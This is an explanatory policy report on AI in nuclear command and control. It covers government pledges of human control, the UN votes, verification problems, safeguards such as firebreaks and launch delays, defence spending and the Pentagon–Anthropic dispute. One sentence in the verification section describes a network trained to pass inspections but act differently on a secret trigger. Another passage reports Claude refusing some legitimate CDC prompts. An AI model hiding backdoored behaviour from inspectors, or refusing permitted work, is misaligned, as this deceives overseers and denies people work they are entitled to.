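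Fear of decapitation can also make people more willing to accept automation. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a war game run by a researcher named Schneider, in which players faced losing control of their nuclear forces. Many of those who feared a total breakdown wanted to automate the launch completely. The players were not heads of government, the game was short and stressful, and they seldom explained how their systems would work. Even so, many readily chose an option that AI Frontiers thinks leaders would never consider.

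If fear is the main motive, countries with small or vulnerable arsenals are the most likely to automate retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

A government could also hand much of the decision to AI without choosing to. Reiner and Wehsener identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged that about 39% were plausible candidates for deep learning. If the systems they did not identify are similar, more than 93 in all could eventually include it. None of the designers they spoke to had announced such plans. But in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker favoured AI in "just about the entire NC3 system", except for automated authority to release weapons.

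Public outrage can't prevent a change that nobody announces, and each added program could leave the president's authority intact on paper. Suppose one program assessed the attack, another picked the closest prepared response, and a third readied the order for the president's approval. That would be very close to Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, and a future president who feared decapitation would need to remove only the approval step.

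## What have governments promised, and which safeguards would give the promises effect?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises are short and cover different things, and rivals have no way to check them. A government could strengthen its own promise by building barriers into its warning system and asking independent experts to look for weaknesses. Slowing launches would protect against more kinds of error, but it would leave some weapons exposed to attack.

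### How far do the promises reach?

An AI error could enter at any point from the first sensor reading to the turning of the launch keys. The UN resolution covers this whole process but is not binding, and each of the other promises covers only part of it.

| When | Who | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | Government policy, which a later president can change |
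| 2022 | Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Government policy |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by two presidents |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions | Policy stated in a law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Resolution, not binding |

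The American, British and French promises are the broadest national ones, because "informing" a decision includes warning a leader of an attack.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could keep it while letting learning software judge whether an attack was under way and showing its leader only the conclusion.

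In section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decisions, according to *Firebreaks*, a European Leadership Network project description. The clause covers the steps after the president has decided, such as turning keys. It states a policy but doesn't ban any particular program.

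Two examples show how much the wording of these promises matters. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software would choose and authorise a nuclear response by itself, would conflict with every promise in the table. A program that combines satellite and radar data and shows officers a single conclusion wouldn't conflict with the Biden–Xi understanding or Section 1638. Whether it conflicts with the 2022 policy depends on what counts as a "critical" action, and on whether an officer who can see only the conclusion counts as being in the loop.

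The second example is becoming more relevant. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission because they help analyse and interpret vast data streams. A year earlier, the previous commander still described much of the adoption as an opportunity. Neither statement shows that anyone has broken the 2022 promise, but software that interprets data for Strategic Command may well be informing a president's decision.

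### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Its delegate said consultations had begun in July 2025 and the text would create no new body and need no budget, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

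The full Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The ninth vote against came from the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No country with nuclear weapons voted in favour, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that confirm this control and oversight and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda for its next session, in 2026.

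The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, still consider it a significant step because it creates some expectations about how nuclear-armed states should behave. They see the opposition as evidence that those states wanted to guard against them.

Russia gave the fullest reasons for voting no. Its delegate argued that the initiative was premature because countries have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and that any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. Russia also wanted the subject discussed as part of wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

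The point about definitions is correct. SIPRI's researchers also found no shared meaning of human control. But states could agree on definitions in the talks that the resolution proposes, so the lack of definitions is a weak reason to oppose those talks.

Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to Mennesson and Harjani, who describe China's reasoning as similar. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as helping to verify it. Several states without nuclear weapons shared the complaint. Australia wanted more about the opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*,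 2025). The omission was therefore a reasonable reason to want a better text, but a government that already promised human control could have voted for this one.

India also abstained. Its delegate said that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in nuclear command needed more discussion and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan, by contrast, objected that the resolution covered too few of the risks, because AI could also affect nuclear weapons from outside the command system, and that it did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

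Mexico had softened its text to attract support. Egypt's delegate regretted that the final version had lost much of its ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" on it anyway.

A second resolution, on military AI in general, divided the nuclear-armed states differently. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voting against. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests they objected to rules about nuclear command rather than to UN discussion of military AI. The American objection was broader. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation now feared the resolution was a first step towards "a global governance regime" for AI.

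On 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and named early-warning systems as one area where AI could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Their boycott is better evidence of their opposition to the treaty than of their views on AI.

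### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026, but officials described the results in different words. After the first, in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

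Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

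If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement would cover more than the 2024 understanding, because "military decisions" include conventional strikes. The broader coverage would be valuable, since AI-assisted attacks on missile launchers or warning satellites could start a nuclear crisis even if nuclear command used no AI. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a target after four seconds is still involved in the decision.

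It would also be hard to hold China to the agreement Bessent described. If Chinese forces fielded a system that chose its own targets, an American diplomat could quote the 2024 wording, which a UN resolution repeats, but that wording covers only nuclear decisions. For anything wider, the diplomat would have only Bessent's recollection of what Xi had agreed to, which China could dispute.

### Why is a promise about software hard to check?

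Past arms control mostly covered objects that inspectors could count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, inspectors could visit missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried, and satellites could photograph silos and bombers. The treaty expired in early 2026, so even these checks have lost their legal basis.

Software is much easier to hide. Satellite images can't show whether a warning centre uses fixed rules or a trained network, because the building and the screens look the same either way. A state could also show inspectors one program and install another after they left.

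The second problem has a partial technical solution. The inspected state could give its rival a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the program's files. Changing a single line of code would change the hash, so inspectors could return later, recalculate it and compare it with the original. But a matching hash would prove only that those files had not changed. Inspectors would still need to know that the warning centre was running those files and no others.

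Inspectors would also need to know what the program did. An expert could in principle read the rules in rule-based software, but a trained network has no such rules. Inspectors could test the network with simulated data, but an owner who wanted to cheat could train it to behave normally in tests and differently when it received a secret signal.

Even an honest government would have good reasons to refuse to let rivals inspect its warning software, because a rival who studied it might learn how to fool it or break into it. A missile inspection doesn't create the same danger, since knowing that a missile carries three warheads doesn't help anyone disable it. Mennesson and Harjani point out that nuclear-armed states are consistently reluctant to disclose any details of their command systems.

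The human part of the promise is the hardest to check. Inspectors might confirm that a person must press a button, but whether that person would have the time, evidence and freedom to refuse depends on training, habits and pressure from superiors. Foreign observers could watch an exercise, but the crew would probably perform better than usual in front of them.

Governments most readily make the promises that need the least checking. Most leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, so promising not to give it to a machine commits them only to what they would do anyway. They have little reason to break that promise unless they fear a surprise attack that would kill them. They have more reason to break a promise to keep machine-learning software out of early warning, because using it might give their state faster or more accurate warnings than its rival.

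A government can still check its own systems, because its experts can read the code, question the crews and see the secret procedures. These checks help to prevent accidents even if no rival believes the results, since a false alarm endangers the country that receives it as much as the country it might attack in response.

### Which safeguards would help?

The proposals differ mainly in whether a country can act alone and in how much military capability it would have to give up.

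| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Could a rival check it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks | An AI error passing unnoticed into a nuclear decision | Hardly | Duplicate equipment and slower assessments |
| Keeping AI out of named functions | Errors by learning software in those functions | Hardly | Losing whatever AI would have done better there |
| Fail-safe reviews | Accidents from weaknesses nobody had looked for | Only that a review took place | Expert time, and secrets shared with more people |
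| Risk-assessment framework | Adoption of software that adds more risk than it removes | Only the published rules | Slower adoption and a danger of false precision |
| Crisis channels | Escalation after an accident, a fake or an ambiguous move | Yes, by using them | Small |
| Treaty | Open adoption of whatever it banned | Not with present methods | Long negotiations, and limits that a cheat could ignore |
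| Lower alert levels | A quick launch after any false alarm | Partly, if the changes are physical | Silo-based missiles more exposed to attack |

A **firebreak** is a technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI-assisted process from leading to nuclear use. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are drawing up a list of options for firebreaks. They plan to test these in tabletop exercises based on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The three organisations call keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient to prevent all conceivable categories of accidents".

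Officers benefited from something like a firebreak in November 1979, when sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers showed them that the attack on their screens was false. A modern version might be a rule that one of the two sensor systems must never use learning software. The false-alarm example used earlier shows what this could achieve. Two AI-assisted sensors that each give a false alarm once in 100,000 days, with the second repeating a tenth of the first's errors, would jointly report a false attack once in a million days. Suppose the second sensor instead kept its old software, gave false alarms ten times as often, and made completely independent errors. The two would then jointly report a false attack only once in a billion days:

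(1 ÷ 100,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The numbers are invented, but they show why a worse sensor can be the better second check. But to keep that check, the government would have to maintain old software, train crews to read its output, and resist pressure to replace it each time the newer program did better in a test.

**Banning AI from specific functions** would be simpler to write into orders than a general promise of human control. A government could ban AI from authorising a launch, judging whether an attack is real, or drafting strike options, but it would first have to define AI. Mennesson and Harjani limit the term to systems trained on large datasets, so a ban using their definition would not cover the rule-based programs that have processed warnings for decades.

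American, British and French policy already excludes AI from authorising launches, so a ban on that use would require almost no change from those governments. A ban on using AI to assess attacks is harder to justify in every case, because leaders might get a worse warning without AI if fixed rules can't predict where a hypersonic glider is heading. Even a strict ban might not keep out AI's influence, since an analyst might use a language model to write the intelligence summary that officers compare with the warning. The ban would therefore have to cover the information used in an assessment as well as the assessment itself, and somebody would have to trace where each report came from.

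A **fail-safe review** is a comprehensive independent examination of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The European Leadership Network has recommended that nuclear powers hold such reviews, taking possible malfunctions into account.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show why a review should be comprehensive. The rules for test computers introduced after the first alarm didn't stop simulated data from entering by other routes, or a faulty chip from causing two more alarms. Each repair dealt with only the last failure, but a broader review might have examined how any false data could reach the command posts.

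Reviewers need enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. A review of a radar might stay useful for years, but a review of an AI program would go out of date sooner, because a supplier can retrain the program in a week and the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't. A government that wanted lasting protection would have to repeat the relevant part of the review after every major update. Rivals would probably never see the findings, though they could learn that a review had happened and copy the practice.

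A **risk-assessment framework** would set a limit on the chance of an accidental launch and require officials to estimate how each new program would change that chance. Regulators do something similar for serious accidents at civilian nuclear reactors, breaking an accident into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

Suppose a serious false alarm reaches warning officers once in ten years, they fail to recognise it one time in a hundred, and a leader who receives it orders a launch one time in a hundred. The yearly risk is:

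0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose new software reduces false alarms to one in a hundred years, but the officers see only its verdict and so miss half of them:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 20,000

The system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but the risk of accidental war is five times higher. An official who looked only at the false-alarm rate would have approved the program. The framework would make that official ask what happens to the human check, which is useful even though nobody can measure these probabilities well. But people may start to treat the guesses as facts. Officials would do better to use them to compare designs than to announce that a system is safe.

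The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that the United States had no official measures for comparing a proposed use of AI with alternatives, so even a rough framework would be an improvement.

**Crisis channels** let governments explain an accident or ask about a suspicious move before they respond. The channel the United States announced with China in September 2026 could, for example, let one side explain that a software fault had caused a drone to stray. Governments can check a channel by testing it, and neither side has to reveal its software.

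A call probably couldn't settle much during an apparent missile attack, when an American president might have less than ten minutes to decide and would need an interpreter. It would be more useful hours or days earlier, for instance after a fake recording had prompted a country to move its missile launchers out of their bases. The callers would need a reliable way to prove who they were, because AI can imitate a president's voice. The message also has to reach the right people. Norway had told Russia about its 1995 research rocket weeks before the launch, but the radar crews who detected it didn't know.

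### Would a treaty be worth having?

A broad treaty is unlikely. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a resolution that imposed no legal duties, and the other three abstained. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on longer and produced no binding rules. In November 2026, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

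A treaty might be easier to negotiate if it said only that no machine may order a nuclear launch, because governments would avoid most of the argument about what human control means in early warning. Russia might still have to explain what Perimeter does, and a country that had a small arsenal and feared losing its leaders might refuse to join.

Nobody could verify such a treaty with present methods, so a government could break it in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The comparison isn't exact, because Soviet leaders wanted the weapons they had promised to give up, while few leaders seem to want a machine that can start a war without their approval.

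An unverified treaty could also do some good inside the countries that signed it. Officers could cite it when refusing to build a banned system, and lawyers would have to consider it before approving one. The 2022 American policy already gives American officers and lawyers some of this support, but a president can replace a policy much more quietly than leave a treaty. The treaty would do less good in states where officers and lawyers can't safely object, so it would restrain some governments much more than others.

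### Slowing down the launch

The remaining proposal is to make it impossible for a country to launch its land-based missiles until an hour after deciding to. This would limit the damage from bad warnings even if the problems with AI remained unsolved, because the country would have time to find out whether an attack was real. An hour would have been long enough in three past false alarms. Officers recognised the one in November 1979 within about eight minutes, the Soviet one in 1983 reportedly lasted less than ten, and the threat conference of 3 June 1980 closed after 32.

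The delay would also be long enough to expose errors that no officer could detect. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so even if poisoned data made every screen show a perfect picture of an attack, the absence of explosions after that time would reveal that it was false. None of the other safeguards can do this, because they all depend on someone noticing a fault or having designed the right barrier in advance.

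Governments could lower alert levels in several ways. A president could order the military to stop planning to launch on warning, which would change procedures but not equipment. Engineers could install a device that delays launch, or crews could store warheads away from the missiles. Inspectors could check for stored warheads if governments let them in, but a rival could not see a change in plans, just as it could not see a change in software.

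Opponents of taking missiles off high alert worry most about a serious crisis, when governments would be tempted to reverse the step. A rival watching by satellite might see warheads being put back on missiles and take this as preparation for an attack. The side that finished first might also gain an advantage, so a measure that reduced the danger in peacetime could start a race to return to high alert in a crisis. A long, fixed delay built into the equipment would be harder to reverse quickly, but military planners would be more reluctant to accept it for that reason.

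How much a country would risk by making this change also depends on where it keeps its weapons. Britain keeps its whole arsenal on submarines, so it has no silos to lose. The United States would still have its submarines, but Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping prompt launch as a deterrent, which counts against the change. A country with most of its warheads on land would risk much more.

A reasonable first step for the United States would be to keep its missiles ready but stop planning and training to launch them on warning of an attack. Russian planners couldn't verify the change and might not believe it, so it would do little to reassure them. But it would make an American launch in response to a false alarm less likely, and a president could order it without Russian or Chinese agreement.

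## Who builds these systems, and what do they gain from them?

Critics who think companies are pushing AI into nuclear systems often quote Dwight Eisenhower. In his last speech as US president, on 17 January 1961, he pointed out that the country had no arms industry before the Second World War but now had a permanent and enormous one, alongside a defence establishment of three and a half million people. He called the combination the military-industrial complex and warned against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

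The word "unsought" matters because an arms maker can distort policy without trying to. If a town depends on a missile factory, its representative in Congress will probably defend the missile whether or not the company asks. In the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, Eisenhower speaks of an "imperative need" for the industry, and he doesn't claim that arms makers start wars. He thought that only "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" could keep the industry compatible with liberty.

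Eisenhower also warned that public policy could become captive to a "scientific-technological elite", and that government money might come to dominate research. AI has partly reversed the second danger, since private companies now lead its development and the armed forces buy from them.

Governments also build the military-industrial complex. Critics can fault Eisenhower for overlooking how his own nuclear policy helped it grow, according to an introduction to his *Farewell Address* (1961) on the website Teaching American History.

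Nearly all the money for nuclear command goes to satellites, radios, command centres and their upkeep, and the companies that make the best-known AI models earn little from it. Profit helps to explain why nuclear programmes are hard to stop, but there is much weaker evidence that it explains why governments want AI in them.

### How can a supplier influence policy?

A company that wants to sell the Pentagon a program that merges satellite and radar warnings can have its lobbyists explain the program to officials and to the members of Congress who approve the budget. Some of this is useful, because few legislators know much about warning software, but the company has no reason to dwell on the program's weaknesses. The defence industry spends more than $100 million a year on lobbying, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics. Companies have to disclose which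 subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so nobody can work out what share goes to nuclear command.

Campaign money is harder to interpret. Donors linked to defence companies tend to support legislators who sit on defence committees. If a legislator then votes for a company's programme, the money may have changed their position, or the donors may have picked someone who already agreed with them.

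Jobs can influence politicians even if no money changes hands. The Sentinel missile, which is to replace Minuteman III, involves work on 450 silos in five states. Senators from states with missile bases have worked together for years to protect the land-based force. Cancelling Sentinel would take work away from their voters, while the savings would be spread thinly over the whole country.

Staff also move between government and industry. The GAO counted about 1,700 former senior and procurement officials from the Pentagon working for 14 large contractors in 2019. An officer who might later want a job with a supplier has a reason not to be too hard on it now. But a complete ban on such moves could leave the government more dependent on what suppliers tell it, because it would struggle to judge complicated software without hiring people from industry.

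Finally, a government that depends on one supplier can't easily stop working with it. Northrop Grumman was the only bidder for Sentinel's main development contract because its one rival, Boeing, had withdrawn. Governments can also become dependent on a software supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, had become to them, and what they risked if they lost access.

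### What does the United States spend?

The best official forecast, the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), puts the total cost of these forces at $946 billion over ten years. Of this, $154 billion, or about $15 billion a year, is for command, control, communications and early warning. That includes $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. Modernisation accounts for $79 billion of the $154 billion, and the rest is for running and maintaining the systems.

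The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, updates its forecast every two years. In 2017 it expected these systems to cost $58 billion, and the figure has risen in every forecast since. The 2019 and 2023 figures below follow from the increases reported by the Arms Control Association (2021) and the Congressional Budget Office (2025).

| Ten years covered | Forecast for command, control, communications and early warning |
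|---|---|
| 2017–2026 | $58 billion |
| 2019–2028 | $77 billion |
| 2021–2030 | $94 billion |
| 2023–2032 | $117 billion |
| 2025–2034 | $154 billion |

The forecast has grown to more than two and a half times its 2017 level, but the table overstates the change because the figures include inflation and the forecasts cover different years. Each forecast drops two early years and adds two later ones, when more of the new equipment will be in production. For nuclear forces as a whole, this shift in years accounts for 41% of the increase in planned spending between the last two forecasts. Most of the rest comes from programmes that now cost more than planners expected.

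AI is not an obvious cause of the increase. The Congressional Budget Office links the modernisation figure to the Space Force's plans for many more satellites to detect and track missiles, and its cost table has no separate line for AI. Software may account for part of the price of a satellite or ground station, but the published figures don't include that breakdown.

The $2.8 billion contract that the Space Force awarded Boeing in July 2025 is clearly for nuclear command. It pays for strategic communications satellites that will carry orders to nuclear forces even under attack. The armed forces would need such satellites even if neither end of the link used AI.

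Sentinel is partly a nuclear command project. Besides the missile, it includes new command equipment for the silos and their 45 launch control centres, fibre-optic cables to connect them, and equipment for controlling the missiles from aircraft. Its estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. American law requires a review after an increase of that size. The review could have ended the programme, but the Pentagon decided to continue and restructure it. Delays to Sentinel could keep some Minuteman missiles in service until 2050.

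The programme has continued despite an 81% cost overrun, which is what someone worried about the military-industrial complex would expect, but this doesn't prove undue influence. The review traced most of the recent cost growth to the silos, the launch centres and the changeover from the old missile, and rebuilding hundreds of underground sites may be harder than the planners thought. The Congressional Budget Office expects overruns generally and adds $129 billion to its total for nuclear forces to allow for them.

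Overruns are visible, but it is harder to tell whether the Pentagon's main project for connecting its forces, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is succeeding. The project is meant to link sensors and weapons across all the armed services and allied forces, using AI to sort the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton among the companies working on it, and notes that integrating nuclear command is one of the plan's five lines of effort. In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the project and measure progress. Without one, officials have little evidence for checking a supplier's claims about how well its product works.

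Hays finds that too many responsibilities for nuclear command remain divided among several organisations, even though the head of Strategic Command formally leads the whole enterprise. This could give suppliers more influence, because a company that builds several parts of the system may understand the connections between them better than any single office meant to supervise it.

### What do the AI companies sell?

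The companies that develop the most capable language models took up military work late. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic wrote looser terms for national security customers than for other customers. Established defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the drone maker Anduril, formed partnerships with AI companies.

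In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement was to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agreement was for general military work, and even the full amount would have averaged $100 million a year, less than 1% of what the United States spends annually on nuclear command and early warning.

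| Work | Does it concern nuclear command? |
|---|---|
| Boeing's strategic communications satellites | Yes. They will carry orders to nuclear forces |
| New missile-warning satellites | Yes. They will detect and track launches |
| Sentinel | Partly. Much of the work is on silos and missiles, but it includes new command equipment |
| CJADC2 | Partly. It serves conventional forces too, and the plan is to connect nuclear command |
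| The four AI agreements of 2025 | Not according to public descriptions |
| OpenAI's models at the national laboratories | No. The laboratories do research, partly on the security of nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration | No. It produced a filter that spots dangerous questions about nuclear weapons |

A contract in the "no" rows could still affect a nuclear decision. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. As Shanahan warns, Claude's summaries could reach nuclear planners without anyone signing a contract for nuclear AI.

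### Why did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

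The Pentagon replied that decisions about military operations belonged to the government. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", its spokesman wrote (Fortune, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made this argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that officials who make decisions about war answer to the president and the public, while a supplier doesn't. It also argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or limit an important technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything.

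*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked Amodei in early December what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a slightly different account, in which the missile was intercontinental and the meeting was in January. The official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic denies this, according to *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a 'God Complex'* (We Got This Covered, 2026). Michael told The Republic that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed a debate about using AI in Golden Dome, Donald Trump's planned missile defence system.

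The example is about shooting down a missile rather than launching one, so it doesn't directly concern nuclear command. It does raise a fair worry, since a president with less than ten minutes to respond could not spend them negotiating with a software company. But the court found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. In a real attack, officers could have ignored the restriction because it was only a clause in a contract.

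A model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a different version, made for national security work. Still, anyone planning to rely on a language model in an emergency would have to test for such refusals, even if the contract permitted the use.

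On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to dangers such as sabotage or spying. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

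Anthropic refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products on 27 February, and Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

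- **San Francisco, 27 August 2026.** The district court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it had no good reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The court noted that officials were still discussing cooperation on a newer Anthropic model, Mythos.
- **Washington, 25 September 2026.** A federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

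Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Washington ruling did not overturn the one in San Francisco because it addressed a different legal basis. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

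The outcome will matter less for nuclear command than the missile example suggests. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might have ruled out an automatic retaliation system, but neither of the company's limits would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to summarise warning data or draft strike options for a person to choose from.

The Pentagon's clause, which allows every lawful use, would not have stopped it either, because Congress's policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards doesn't ban any particular program. A contract with that clause therefore adds nothing to the government's own promise to keep a human in the loop.

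### Does profit drive AI into nuclear systems?

In the Anthropic case, the pressure came from the military. If profit were the main cause, AI companies would instead be pressing a reluctant military to use their products. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and the year before, Strategic Command had told Congress that it wanted AI to speed up decisions. Suppliers may have privately encouraged these wishes earlier, but the public record doesn't establish that.

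Anthropic's refusal was also expensive. Fortune (2026) judged that the company could afford to lose a defence contract, but the designation threatened far more because it also affected companies that did business with the Pentagon. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company interested only in this year's revenue would probably have signed. Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons to refuse, since a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and it may have expected the Pentagon to back down. Google had already given up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage in 2018, after its workers protested.

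Rivalry between states explains more than the profit motive does. The Soviet Union built Perimeter without shareholders, and one of the Chinese companies that have worked on AI for recognising targets is state-owned. These cases show that a country can automate parts of its nuclear forces without private profit, though they don't rule out institutional self-interest, because state-owned companies and military offices also compete for bigger budgets. Hays, describing the rivalry from the American side, writes that China is becoming a near equal in nuclear weapons and that both China and Russia are deploying weapons that threaten the satellites nuclear command depends on.

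Rivalry and profit are hard to separate because a supplier's best sales argument is that the rival already has something similar. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress can easily check such a claim about China, and a company can benefit from the most alarming estimate of a threat without inventing the threat.

The simplest explanation for most of the spending is that the equipment is old. The Congressional Budget Office expects that the United States will have to refurbish or replace essentially all its nuclear delivery systems and warheads over the next two decades if it wants to keep them, and much of the command system still uses analogue technology. Ageing equipment explains the new satellites and cables far better than it explains the use of AI.

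Profit probably matters most after a government has decided to buy. When Anthropic's representatives raised concerns on 24 February, Hegseth told them that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never done so. If he was right, one company's refusal changes who gets the contract but not what the military does with AI. Competition for the contract thus weakens any limit that a single supplier tries to set, even if no supplier initially wanted AI in nuclear systems.

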